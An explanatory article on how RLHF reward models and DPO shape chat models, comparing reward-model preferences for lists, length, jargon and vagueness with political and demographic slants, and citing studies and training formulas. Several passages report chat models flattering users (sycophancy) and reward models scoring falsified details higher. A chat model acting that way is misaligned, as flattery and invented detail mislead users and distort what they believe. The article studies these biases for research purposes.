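# Reward-model preferences as a source of both stylistic tics and value slants in chat models

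## How reward models are trained and how they shape chat models

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number scoring how good the answer is. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one, and the network learns to give that one the higher score. They then train a chat model, the language model that users talk to, to write answers that get high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used it for the first ChatGPT, and most large developers have used some form of it since.

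Reward models' scores vary with a text's formatting and political leaning as well as its quality. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested formatting by having a language model rewrite answers to add list structure while keeping the rest as constant as it could. In one example, the original answer mentions the health benefits of regular exercise (better heart health, stronger bones and improved mood) in a plain sentence, and the rewrite puts them in a numbered list. The models tested, four of them reward models, preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) paired left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topic, for instance that the law should mandate paid family leave and that employers should decide on it themselves. Three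 openly available reward models all gave the left-leaning side the higher average score over 13,855 such pairs.

Reward models' preferences about the layout of an answer on exercise and the politics of family leave may share an origin, since both appear in the same kind of network, trained on the same kind of data. One possible explanation is that annotators (whoever labels which answer is better) favoured lists and left-leaning positions, or features correlated with them, and optimization then reinforced those preferences. Another is that many value slants were already present in the language model from which developers built the reward model, before annotators compared any answers.

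### From raw text to preference pairs

In pretraining, the first stage, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model does little besides continue text. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, an executive order and a gambling law, much like a badly scraped web page. Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through the later stages of training, answers in two sentences and stops.

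The next stage is instruction tuning. Developers show the network questions with good answers and continue training it to predict the next token, but only in the answers. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe most later work adapts, used about 10,000 examples, mainly written by people, while Tülu 3 used about a million, mainly written by other language models. Papers use "base model" for whatever the next stage starts from, so the term can refer to a model that is only pretrained or one that is already instruction-tuned.

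The next step is to collect comparisons. In the standard setup, as described in *Users as Annotators* (2025), the model being trained answers the same prompt twice and a person picks the better answer. That person may be a paid worker or a user who sees the two answers side by side in a chat window. Because a company can monitor its paid workers but knows much less about its users, *Users as Annotators* proposes drawing the two answers from different models and estimating how attentive a user was from the pattern of their choices.

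Whoever makes the choice, it is recorded as a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the reward model's score is meant to reflect how well an answer meets the criteria annotators used for ranking. But in the standard setup the training data include only the choices, not the criteria, so a choice made for layout is recorded the same way as one made for content.

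An instruction-tuning example gives the model one text to imitate token by token, while a preference pair contrasts two whole answers, including one to avoid. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify, so it is a reasonable place to look for the source of stylistic tics. It is less clear whether values also come from this stage.

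### From choices to scores

Developers usually build the reward model by taking a copy of the instruction-tuned model and adding a small layer that converts its internal state at the last token into a single number, the score. The rest of the network starts with the weights it learned in pretraining and instruction tuning. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) argues that these inherited representations influence the reward model's scores.

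The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A to some prompt and r(B) for the score of answer B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, the gap is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the reward model predicts that annotators would pick A 82 times in 100. The loss is −log of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice, so it is 0.20 if the annotator picked A and 1.70 if the annotator picked B. Training widens the gap slightly after a choice of A and narrows it after a choice of B, when the gradient is about four and a half times as large. Over many comparisons of the same kind, the gap tends to settle where the predicted rate matches the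 observed one.

Since only the gap enters the formula, scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would predict the same choices as 2.0 and 0.5, so the comparisons fix the scores for a prompt only up to an added constant. This is harmless for training, but in *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe a more serious ambiguity. Many reward functions can explain the same comparisons, however large the dataset, and a spurious feature can be indistinguishable in the data from one that actually affects quality.

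Where the labels don't determine a reward model's preferences, something else must, and the starting network is an obvious candidate. This inference from the mathematics doesn't show that any particular slant arose that way, but it does mean that a reward model could get a political slant from its starting network even if the annotators had no political preferences.

### Training the chat model on the scores

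The chat model begins as another copy of the instruction-tuned model. It answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the chat model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Without some restraint this tends to go wrong. The scores are trustworthy only for answers similar to those in the training comparisons, and a model in pursuit of reward can drift far from them, or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. So developers charge the chat model for moving away from its starting point. With π for the chat model, π_ref for a frozen copy of the model it started as, x for a prompt and y for an answer, training maximizes

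average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the answers the chat model gives. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. The number β sets the penalty per unit of divergence, so lowering it lets training move the chat model further from its starting point to increase reward.

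This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take over from earlier work:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. For one prompt, the objective is the average of r − β log(π/π_ref). Writing r as β log exp(r/β) and collecting the logarithms turns this into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

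The trained model's probability for an answer is its starting probability times exp(r/β), divided by Z(x). For two answers to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels, so training multiplies the starting odds of A against B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). If the gap is 1.5, as before, and A and B are the only possible answers, the share of A at the optimum is as follows.

| β | A starts at 50% | A starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
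| 5 | 57% | 13% |
| 1 | 82% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 69% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the chat model starts out equally likely to give answers A and B, then at β = 1 training makes it give A as often as the reward model predicts annotators would prefer it. At lower values of β, the chat model gives the preferred answer more often than that. At β = 0.1 it gives A almost every time, even though the reward model predicts that 18 in 100 annotators would prefer B. The calculation is the same whether A differs from B in style, such as using a numbered list, or in values, such as taking a particular view on family leave.

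The right-hand column shows the effect of the other factor in the formula, the chat model's starting probabilities. With the same rewards and the same β, a chat model that seldom gave answer A at first can still give it much less often after training than one that started with even odds, and only a low β removes the difference. The base model can therefore influence the chat model through both the network the reward model was built from and the chat model's starting probabilities. A slant in the finished chat model could come from either of these or from the labels.

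The formula describes an ideal end point that a real training run approximates. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards. As Lamparth and colleagues note, multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β by c, so two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can still produce different chat models if one spreads its scores more widely. One of their experiments used a β of 0.02, which looks very small next to the values in the table, but the comparison means little without the spread of that reward model's scores.

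Papers also differ in what β means. Christian and colleagues write the optimum with exp(β · r) and give the penalty a strength of 1/β, so a large β in their paper means a weak penalty. Here β is always the strength of the penalty and the exponent is r/β, as in Rafailov and colleagues.

### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the same preference pairs and skips the reward model. It turns the formula for the optimum around. If every reward function has a best chat model, then a chat model can also stand for the reward function that it would be best for:

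r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But Bradley-Terry needs only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, and in the gap Z(x) drops out. What remains is a loss that involves nothing except the chat model, its frozen starting copy and the labelled pair:

loss = −log σ( β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) ).

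The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the implicit reward, which is high for an answer that training has made more likely. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger changes when the rejected answer has the higher implicit reward.

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one. The implicit gap is only about 0.14, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 53%. Reaching the 82% of the earlier example requires shifting the odds between the two answers by a factor of e^15, about 3.3 million. Because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, this shift amounts to only about 2.5% per token when spread evenly over two answers of 300 tokens each.

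DPO doesn't remove these causes. It trains on the same preference pairs and uses the same Bradley-Terry assumption to connect them to reward. For this reason, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* extends almost all of its analysis to DPO, and Fulay and colleagues warn that the datasets may carry annotators' values and preferences even where no explicit reward model exists. But DPO has no separately initialized scoring network that could introduce a slant, so the base model's influence has to come through the chat model's own starting point.

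In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert judges that reinforcement learning has continued to prevail, though the alternatives are simpler. Both methods remain in use. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a preference stage that uses DPO.

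### Who supplies the labels now

Some of the feedback in RLHF now comes from language models instead of humans. Developers can ask a model which of two answers is better, which Lambert calls a default method in the research literature. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the work that introduced the term "RL from AI feedback", a feedback model receives a prompt, two answers marked (A) and (B), and a principle from a written list, and selects the answer that fits the principle better. Early versions compared the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B"; newer ones have the model reason in writing first. Developers use AI feedback mostly because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while one from a leading language model costs less than a cent.

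Some preference datasets are built without judging the completions. The one used in *Olmo 3* pairs completions that differ clearly in capability, on the theory that the gap within a pair matters more than the quality of either side. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) uses data of this kind, pairing reasoning text from Qwen3-32B with text from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B, so model size takes the place of an annotator's judgment. A model trained on these pairs presumably also learns whatever else distinguishes the large Qwen model from the small one, in style or outlook.

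Human labels are still in use. Lambert says companies regard them as a competitive advantage, and some research supports sending the hard comparisons to people and the rest to a model. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still lists preference data used during reinforcement learning as part of the model's training text. The later stages of training now combine preference training with other methods, especially reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics.

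Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are high in noise and low in bias, while labels from language models are low in noise and high in bias. This is a practitioner's summary, not a measurement, and it may understate the bias of annotators, whose tastes are one possible source of the tics and slants. The difference in noise can greatly change the reward model's scores. If annotators pick the list in 55% of otherwise equal pairs, the score gap that best fits their choices is about 0.2. If a language model picks it in 90%, the gap is about 2.2, or eleven times as large. The chat model's odds of producing the list depend on exp(gap/β).

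## What counts as a stylistic tic, a value slant and a shared source

Calling a reward model's preference a bias requires a standard to compare it with. A preference for lists, for example, isn't enough to show bias, because readers may prefer lists too. Two papers from 2026 give exact but different definitions of this standard.

### Two definitions of a reward-model bias

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, compare the reward model with a trusted judge. They start from an attribute A, which can be any feature of a text that one can describe in a phrase and check for, such as ending with "Hope this helps!". A language model rewrites answers to produce counterfactual pairs, two versions of one answer that differ as nearly as possible only in A. Over many such pairs,

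R(A) = average of r(x, version with A) − r(x, version without A),

J(A) = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with A, counting a tie as half.

The reward model is biased toward an attribute A if adding A raises the score on average (R(A) > 0) but the judge prefers the version with A less than half the time (J(A) < 0.5). The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for human readers. The oddest such attribute was triple spaces between words, tested on prompts that ask for the assistant's opinion of political events or figures. The extra spaces raised scores from Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, by 0.41 on average, but the judge preferred the spaced version only about 3% of the time.

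Skew measures how often a feature raises the score, whereas R(A) is the average score difference, so a feature with a high skew can still earn little or even negative reward on average. For example, if a list raises the score by 0.1 in nine pairs and lowers it by 2 in the tenth, the skew toward lists is 90% but R(A) is −0.11.

Lamparth and colleagues use a different standard, a "true reward", meaning the score an answer deserves. They fix a list of features φ₁ to φ_K, such as length, politeness and hedging. Feature φᵢ is spurious if

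E[true reward | x, φ₁, …, φ_K] does not depend on φᵢ.

Suppose readers value only the number of useful facts in an answer. Longer answers tend to contain more facts, so length correlates with the true reward. But among answers with equally many facts, the longer one is no better, so length is spurious, and a reward model that rewards it is making an error. If the fact count is missing from the list of features, however, length becomes informative and is no longer spurious. Lamparth and colleagues think length is partly informative in practice too, because comprehensive answers take more words, and they accept that their definition will miss some biases for this reason.

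Read strictly, the two definitions hardly overlap. An invented quotation makes an answer worse, so the true reward depends on it and it isn't spurious. A reward model that favors it gets the sign wrong, which is the kind of error Wang and colleagues' definition covers. When they added false details to answers about made-up events, Skywork-V2-8B's scores rose by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the falsified version in only 16% of pairs. A choice between two synonyms that readers don't care about is spurious, but J(A) is 0.5, so by Wang and colleagues' definition a reward model that always favors one of them has no bias. Neither definition covers a feature that readers like a little and the reward model strongly favors, as may well be true of lists.

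In all these cases the reward model is biased, which here means that its score changes with a feature by more than the standard warrants, or in the wrong direction. Bias is always relative to a standard and a set of prompts. A stylistic tic is a recurring feature of form that appears in a chat model's answers more often than readers want and doesn't change what the answers claim. Reward-model bias can produce such tics.

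### Why political content needs a different measure

Both definitions need a judge who knows which answer is better. It is safe to assume such a judge for triple spacing, and Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little as long as the judge is capable and shares broadly human values. But if the attribute is support for mandatory paid family leave, the result depends on who judges. A reward model that favours the mandate will seem biased to a judge who opposes it, but not to one who also favours it.

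Capable judges disagree even on the narrower question of whether a model treats both sides alike. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which OpenAI's GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts for even-handedness, alongside the Claude models that normally do the grading. The graders disagreed most about Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request. Wang and colleagues say their method also works for comparing two models when neither is clearly better. Used that way, it finds disagreements, but someone else has to decide which model, if either, is at fault.

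The idea of a true reward has the same problem. Suppose that readers who support the mandate value the left-leaning answer 1 point above the right-leaning one, and that opponents value it 1 point below. In an evenly split population the average difference is zero, so political side is spurious and any lean in the reward model is a bias. If 60 percent of the population supports the mandate and 40 percent opposes it, the average difference is 0.2 points, and the same mild left lean that was a bias in the first population is accurate in this one.

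Real annotator pools differ in this way. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Findeis and colleagues (2025), who tested how well a simple principle, preferring neutrality over information, reproduces human choices. The principle matched 58.0% of the labels on the relevant part of PRISM, a preference dataset, but only 40.8%, worse than chance, on the relevant part of Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. Lamparth and colleagues also cite a study outside politics, in which three psychiatrists scored the same answers under a shared rubric and hardly agreed (their intraclass correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement, ran from 0.09 to 0.30). The researchers used interviews to trace the differences to incompatible clinical frameworks.

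Counting any departure from political neutrality as bias requires a definition of neutrality. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias "in any direction", but OpenAI had to write its own working definition to measure this. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias*, the company regards political bias as an open research problem on which the industry has no agreed definition.

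Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that there is no neutral point to measure from. Moderate views are also a political position, declining to take a side tends to help whichever side is already stronger, and the ideal of neutrality rests on particular values such as tolerance. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023) asks whether a neutral position on climate change would state the scientific consensus or acknowledge the sceptics. On that topic, a judge can at least check factual claims against a body of evidence, whichever party they suit. There may be no comparable evidence for the family-leave question. Fisher and colleagues conclude that answers can still be more or less neutral, and that developers have to choose which approximation of neutrality they want.

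Researchers can also ask users whether they perceive a slant. Political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly perceive a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. This method avoids relying on a single judge, but the result again depends on who is in the sample.

A simpler approach is to measure only the direction of a preference, without claiming that it is an error. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) do this for comparisons that have no correct answer, such as two sentences that differ only in a male or female pronoun. They compute p, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores one variant higher, and report the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). A reward model that prefers the female version in 60% of pairs gets 0.41, and one with no preference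 gets zero.

Slants need to be measured topic by topic because a total near zero can hide opposite slants. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that leading reward models gave higher scores to sentences that go against stereotypes of race and religion, but gave higher scores to stereotypical ones about gender and profession. Added together, these slants nearly cancelled.

A value slant is a systematic tendency to favour one side, group or value where reasonable people differ. The term describes only the direction of the tendency, leaving open whether it is too large or should exist at all. Calling something a tic already implies that there is too much of it, so any test of whether tics and slants share a source has to compare the skews themselves and leave aside whether they are faults.

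### Hard cases

A workable test for telling form from content is whether someone could accept one version and reject the other. Nobody could do that with a numbered list and a plain sentence about exercise that make the same claims, but most people would with the two statements on family leave. Several common traits don't fit clearly into either category.

**Hedging.** Hedging is a tic when it is spread evenly over all topics, and a slant when a model hedges one party's claims more than the other's. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for the scores that one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, gave to 50 pairs of answers. The features they pointed to included quantified uncertainty, redundant elaboration and polished language, all of which can make an answer look more credible without improving it. A decorative "roughly 70% likely" is close to a pure tic, but even a hedge like that changes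 the claim, which matters a good deal on some subjects. Fisher and colleagues turned 48 statements based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights into opinion questions. GPT-4o answered 64.6% of them directly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet laid out several viewpoints in 68.8% of cases and avoided the question in another 16.7%. Hedging can take a position here, because presenting a right as one view among several concedes that it is open to dispute. These figures come from older chat models and don't measure any reward model's preferences.

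A sycophantic model tells both left-wing and right-wing users that they are right. If half the users are on each side, its average lean is zero, so a study that averages over users will miss the bias, even though no user gets a balanced answer. Fisher and colleagues distinguish uniform neutrality, where the answer stays the same whoever asks, from reflective neutrality, where the system mirrors the user's own bias. Sycophancy violates uniform neutrality and comes close to reflective neutrality. OpenAI's evaluation counts it as political bias. MediaPost lists language that amplifies the user's slant among the three main forms the company found, along with stating personal opinions and covering one side more than the other. Sycophancy is best treated as a separate bias, because it changes what the answer claims, which a tic doesn't, and has no fixed side, which a slant in the sense used here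 does.

One candidate from Wang and colleagues' search was a stock disclaimer of neutrality, an opening sentence in which the model promises "objective analysis without personal or political bias". Only 0.4% of answers had it to begin with. The sentence adds no information about the politician or event in question, and it is a tic if it appears equally often before praise and criticism of both parties. If it appears mainly when the user asks about one party, it becomes part of a slant. Fisher and colleagues similarly note that refusing political requests from only one side makes a system biased overall. Even as a tic, the disclaimer can do harm, because a reader may trust a slanted answer more after being told it is objective.

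**Dialect.** Rewriting an answer from standard American English into African American English can leave every claim intact, so by the test above the difference is one of form. But a reward model that scores African American English lower also penalizes the way a group of people write. The pronoun pairs are similar, because they change only a pronoun and keep the context fixed, yet they measure gender bias. When a feature of form is tied to a group, the definition of a slant should take precedence.

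Borderline traits such as hedging are poor evidence for the shared-source claim. Hedging can count as either style or politics depending on the sentence, so finding that "both" come from preference training would prove very little. Better test cases are traits that clearly differ, such as list formatting and views on family leave.

### Three readings of the shared-source claim

The claim that tics and slants have the same causes in preference training can mean that both arise at the same training stage, that both come from the same annotators, or that the same mechanism of learning and optimization produces both. One of these can be true when another is false, and different observations are relevant to each.

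On the stage reading, both kinds of preference are absent, or much weaker, before training on preference pairs. Researchers can test this by comparing preferences before and after that training. If the rates of preferring lists and left-leaning answers both start near 50% and rise, that supports the reading. If the political skew is already at full strength beforehand, that counts against it and favours Christian and colleagues' view that reward models inherit their values from pretraining. The comparison is awkward because the starting network has no layer that produces scores. Researchers have to use a substitute, such as the probability the network gives to each version of an answer, and that measure penalizes length almost automatically.

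Another design keeps the preference training fixed and changes the base model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) includes three reward models from Skywork's second series, built with the same training pipeline on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. If political skews differed between the Llama and Qwen models while layout preferences stayed the same, that would be evidence against the stage reading, at least for politics. However, Skywork built its Llama reward model from the Instruct version, which Meta had already trained on its own preference data. A slant inherited from that model could have come from pretraining or from Meta's preference data, and separating the two would require starting from a model that had only been pretrained.

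If annotators are the shared source, tics and slants both come from the people or models who choose between answers. To test this, one could have a different pool label the same pairs and then train from the same starting network. The annotator explanation would gain support if both skews moved in the directions in which the new pool's choices differ. For the result to be informative, the new pool has to differ from the old one in both its stylistic and its political preferences. If the two pools had opposite politics but the same fondness for lists, only the political skew would shift, even if annotators were the source of both. The PRISM and Chatbot Arena figures don't provide this test, since the two datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as in their voters. One could also check whether the same individuals within a pool choose both lists and left-leaning answers. That would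 test a stronger claim, because a pool can supply both preferences through different members.

The mechanism reading is nearly trivial in its loose form, since the same loss and the same exp(gap/β) apply to every preference. One more specific version, which is worth testing, predicts that the preferences are coupled, so that removing one changes the other. When Lamparth and colleagues penalized length during training, the chat model expressed more confidence, but its sycophancy did not change significantly. Coupling between a stylistic preference and a political slant could be tested by removing the preference and measuring the slant. A shift in the slant would support coupling, and no shift would refute it for that pair, though both features could still have been learned in the same way.

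A sharper test, which wouldn't depend on coupling, would be to construct preference data in which lists and left-leaning answers each win 70% of otherwise equal pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each feature should produce a reward gap of about 0.85. If the political gap were twice or half that, something other than the shared mechanism would be affecting it, most likely the starting network.

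The remaining kind of evidence is a correlation across many reward models. Ghazaryan and Dönmez used a method that could be adapted to look for one. Over 24 models, scores on a standard quality benchmark correlated with avoiding racial stereotypes (ρ = 0.56) and religious ones (0.52), but not with avoiding gender stereotypes (−0.37). Replacing the benchmark with a measure of stylistic skew would show whether reward models that favor lists more strongly also have stronger political slants. Each model has its own scale, so the comparison needs skews or log-odds rather than raw scores. It also needs a signed value for each topic, because opposite slants would cancel if topics were combined.

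A positive correlation would suggest a common cause but couldn't identify it. Many of these models share base models and training data, so the 24 models aren't independent observations. Comparing models within one base family, and then models from one developer across families, would help narrow down the cause. A correlation near zero wouldn't rule out a common cause. If all the developers had used much the same annotators, those annotators could have strongly influenced every model without causing the differences between them. Unreliable value scores could also hide a real relationship. For example, INF-ORM-70B ranked 39.4% of one set of everyday moral contrasts correctly under Ghazaryan and Dönmez's standard template, and 99.6% when the prompt included an instruction.

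### From a common cause to a common kind of fault

Suppose one of these readings turns out to be right. It is tempting to go on as follows:

1. Reward models acquire their preference for lists and similar features from preference training.
2. They acquire their political and demographic slants from preference training too.
3. The preference for lists is a minor fault that costs readers little and that developers can correct without controversy.
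4. Therefore the slants are also minor faults, and developers can correct them in the same way.

Premise 2 is the one under dispute, but even if it is true, the conclusion doesn't follow. The argument also needs the premise that traits with the same cause do the same amount of harm and call for the same correction, which is hard to believe. An annotator in a hurry might pick whichever answer looks more finished, rewarding a tidy list in one pair and a confident but false statement about a drug dose in the next. The cause is the same, but only the false statement could put somebody in hospital. Lamparth and colleagues' classification also allows the same process to have outcomes that differ in harm. When removing one bias pushes a chat model toward another, they call the outcome neutral if the true reward stays the same and harmful if it falls.

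The reverse argument also fails. Even if political slants are serious, a chat model's bullet points aren't serious just because they came from the same annotators. The harm a trait does depends on what it leads readers to believe or do, how many people read it, and whether they can notice it and allow for it. Readers can usually see a list, but a small, consistent slant in how a chat model describes family leave is much harder to spot in any single answer.

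A common cause would support the more modest conclusion that one intervention could affect both traits. If annotators are the source of both, replacing them should change both. But a developer who wants fewer lists already knows what to change and can ask readers when the lists are few enough. To correct a slant on family leave, the developer first has to decide what the reward model should prefer, and can't work that out just from knowing where the slant came from.

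## Reward models' preference for length, lists and layout

A developer can decide how strongly a reward model should favour lists by asking readers. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for lists and four other features that language models tend to overuse: length, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They measured how much reward models favoured answers with more of each feature, and had people choose between the same pairs of answers. Length, list structure and most jargon are matters of form. Vagueness and sycophancy aren't strictly tics, but they make a useful comparison.

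### Testing one feature at a time

Ordinary answers make it hard to isolate a reward model's preference for one feature, because the longer of two answers usually also contains more facts, and often more headings and technical terms. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore made counterfactual pairs. For each question, GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to have more of a feature, and then rewrote that version to have less of it. The test compares only the two rewrites. Language models also make unrequested changes when they rewrite text, such as smoothing the grammar, and a reward model comparing the original with a rewrite might respond to those changes. Comparing two rewrites should largely cancel them out.

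The rewriting is still imperfect, because making a response longer can also add information. In the paper's example, the rewrite expands a sentence about how exercise helps the heart, the muscles and stress to mention jogging, cycling, thirty minutes a day and cortisol. The appendix also lists the prompt for removing flattery in place of the one for removing structure, presumably a copying error.

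The study used 100 questions for each feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon were single sentences from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and the vagueness questions were mostly about research on language processing. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The judges were crowd workers in the United States and Britain, except on vagueness. Those questions needed specialist knowledge, so Bharadwaj and colleagues judged those pairs themselves. Because they knew what the study was looking for, the human baseline for vagueness is less trustworthy than the others.

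The four reward models have between 2 and 27 billion parameters and are based on Google's Gemma 2 or Meta's Llama 3 models. All four learned from version 0.2 of Skywork's collection of about 80,000 preference pairs.

### Where reward models and readers disagree

The reward models' 89.5% skew toward lists is about the same as the human judges', but the two differ widely on length and jargon.

| Feature | Reward models' skew | Human skew |
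|---|---|---|
| List structure | 89.5% | about the same |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

The reward models picked the longer answer in most pairs, while people picked it in a third. The reward models were close to neutral on jargon, choosing the answer with more of it 47.5% of the time, whereas human readers strongly disliked it. The models' skew toward vague answers was about 61%, well above that of the human judges, and their skew toward sycophantic answers was slightly below the judges'.

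A reward model and human raters can favor a feature equally often and still disagree about individual pairs, so Bharadwaj and colleagues also report miscalibration, the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's. Miscalibration averaged 39.4% over the five features. It was by far the lowest for structure, at 12.6%, and averaged about 46% over the other four, not far from the 50% that random choices would produce.

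Miscalibration, the share of pairs in which reward models and people disagreed, was highest for jargon and vagueness, at above 50%. If a reward model picked the jargon-heavy version in 47.5% of pairs and people picked it in 20.9%, with no relation between their choices, they would disagree in about 49% of pairs (0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209). The reward models did no better than that, so their choices on jargon did not help predict which version people would prefer.

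The reward models' relatively low disagreement with people about lists doesn't show that they can tell when a reader would prefer prose. If people chose the list in about 90% of pairs, a rule of always choosing the list would disagree with them in about 10%, slightly less often than the reward models did. The reward models do match people's general preference for lists, but the study may overstate that preference, because its instructions told the crowd workers to "pay close attention to the content and formatting" of the answers.

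The baseline for length has a different weakness, which is that the three judges usually split two to one. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, so it can't fall below 66.7%. For length it was 71.9%, so only about 16% of the counted votes were unanimous. A majority preferred the shorter version of most answers, but no reward model could agree closely with all three judges.

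### How far the labels explain these preferences

If annotators are the source of a tic, they should have favored it when choosing between answers in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues checked a sample of 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork collection. Annotators had chosen the list in 65.5% of pairs where only one answer was a list, and the answer with jargon in 54.4% of pairs where only one contained jargon.

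The 65.5% in the labels and the 89.5% in the reward models measure different things, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the models exaggerate the annotators' preference. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 65.5% preference corresponds to a score gap of about 0.64. A reward model that gave every list exactly that bonus, and scored responses equally otherwise, would match the annotators' preference perfectly. Its skew would still be 100%, because skew depends only on which response scores higher. The labels are therefore enough to explain the reward models' preference for lists.

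Reward models do less well with the other features. Bharadwaj and colleagues computed the correlation between how much more of a feature one answer had and whether that answer won. On the counterfactual pairs, averaged over the five features, it was −0.12 for the human judges and +0.36 for a reward model. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's preferences than of people's, but this compares only the sizes of the correlations, and their opposite signs matter more. A reward model that was a noisy copy of human taste would show a weaker correlation in the same direction. This one gives higher scores, on average, to features that people mildly dislike, so a chat model trained on those scores would be rewarded for writing answers that readers like less.

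The training labels don't explain the reversal either. For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the correlation in the sample of training pairs was much the same as in the human judges' pairs, where the longer version usually lost. The annotators didn't favor length or vagueness, so the reward models can't have learned those preferences from them in any simple way.

The reward model could still have learned to prefer length from the labels, but less directly. Longer answers might lose on average because many of those in the data have other faults, yet win against shorter answers that are otherwise similar, and a reward model could learn that pattern. The 2,500 pairs may also be unrepresentative of the other 77,500. Or the preference may already have been present in the network from which the reward model was trained. The correlations can't distinguish between these possibilities, but they do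 rule out the simplest explanation based on the annotators, which is that they liked long answers and the reward model learned to do the same.

The labels could account for more of the preference when the annotator is a language model. Bharadwaj and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge the same pairs. These models differed from people most on length and vagueness, and they chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Preference data labelled by models like these would favour longer responses before a reward model was trained on it.

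### Retraining against a feature

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the preferences with extra data. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as padding or jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. They continued training the four reward models on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature. The changes below are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

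| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench, a standard quality benchmark, hardly changed. However, there is clear evidence that the reward models came to agree with people more often only for jargon and vagueness. They chose the longer answer less often, but did not become noticeably better at predicting which long answers people would like.

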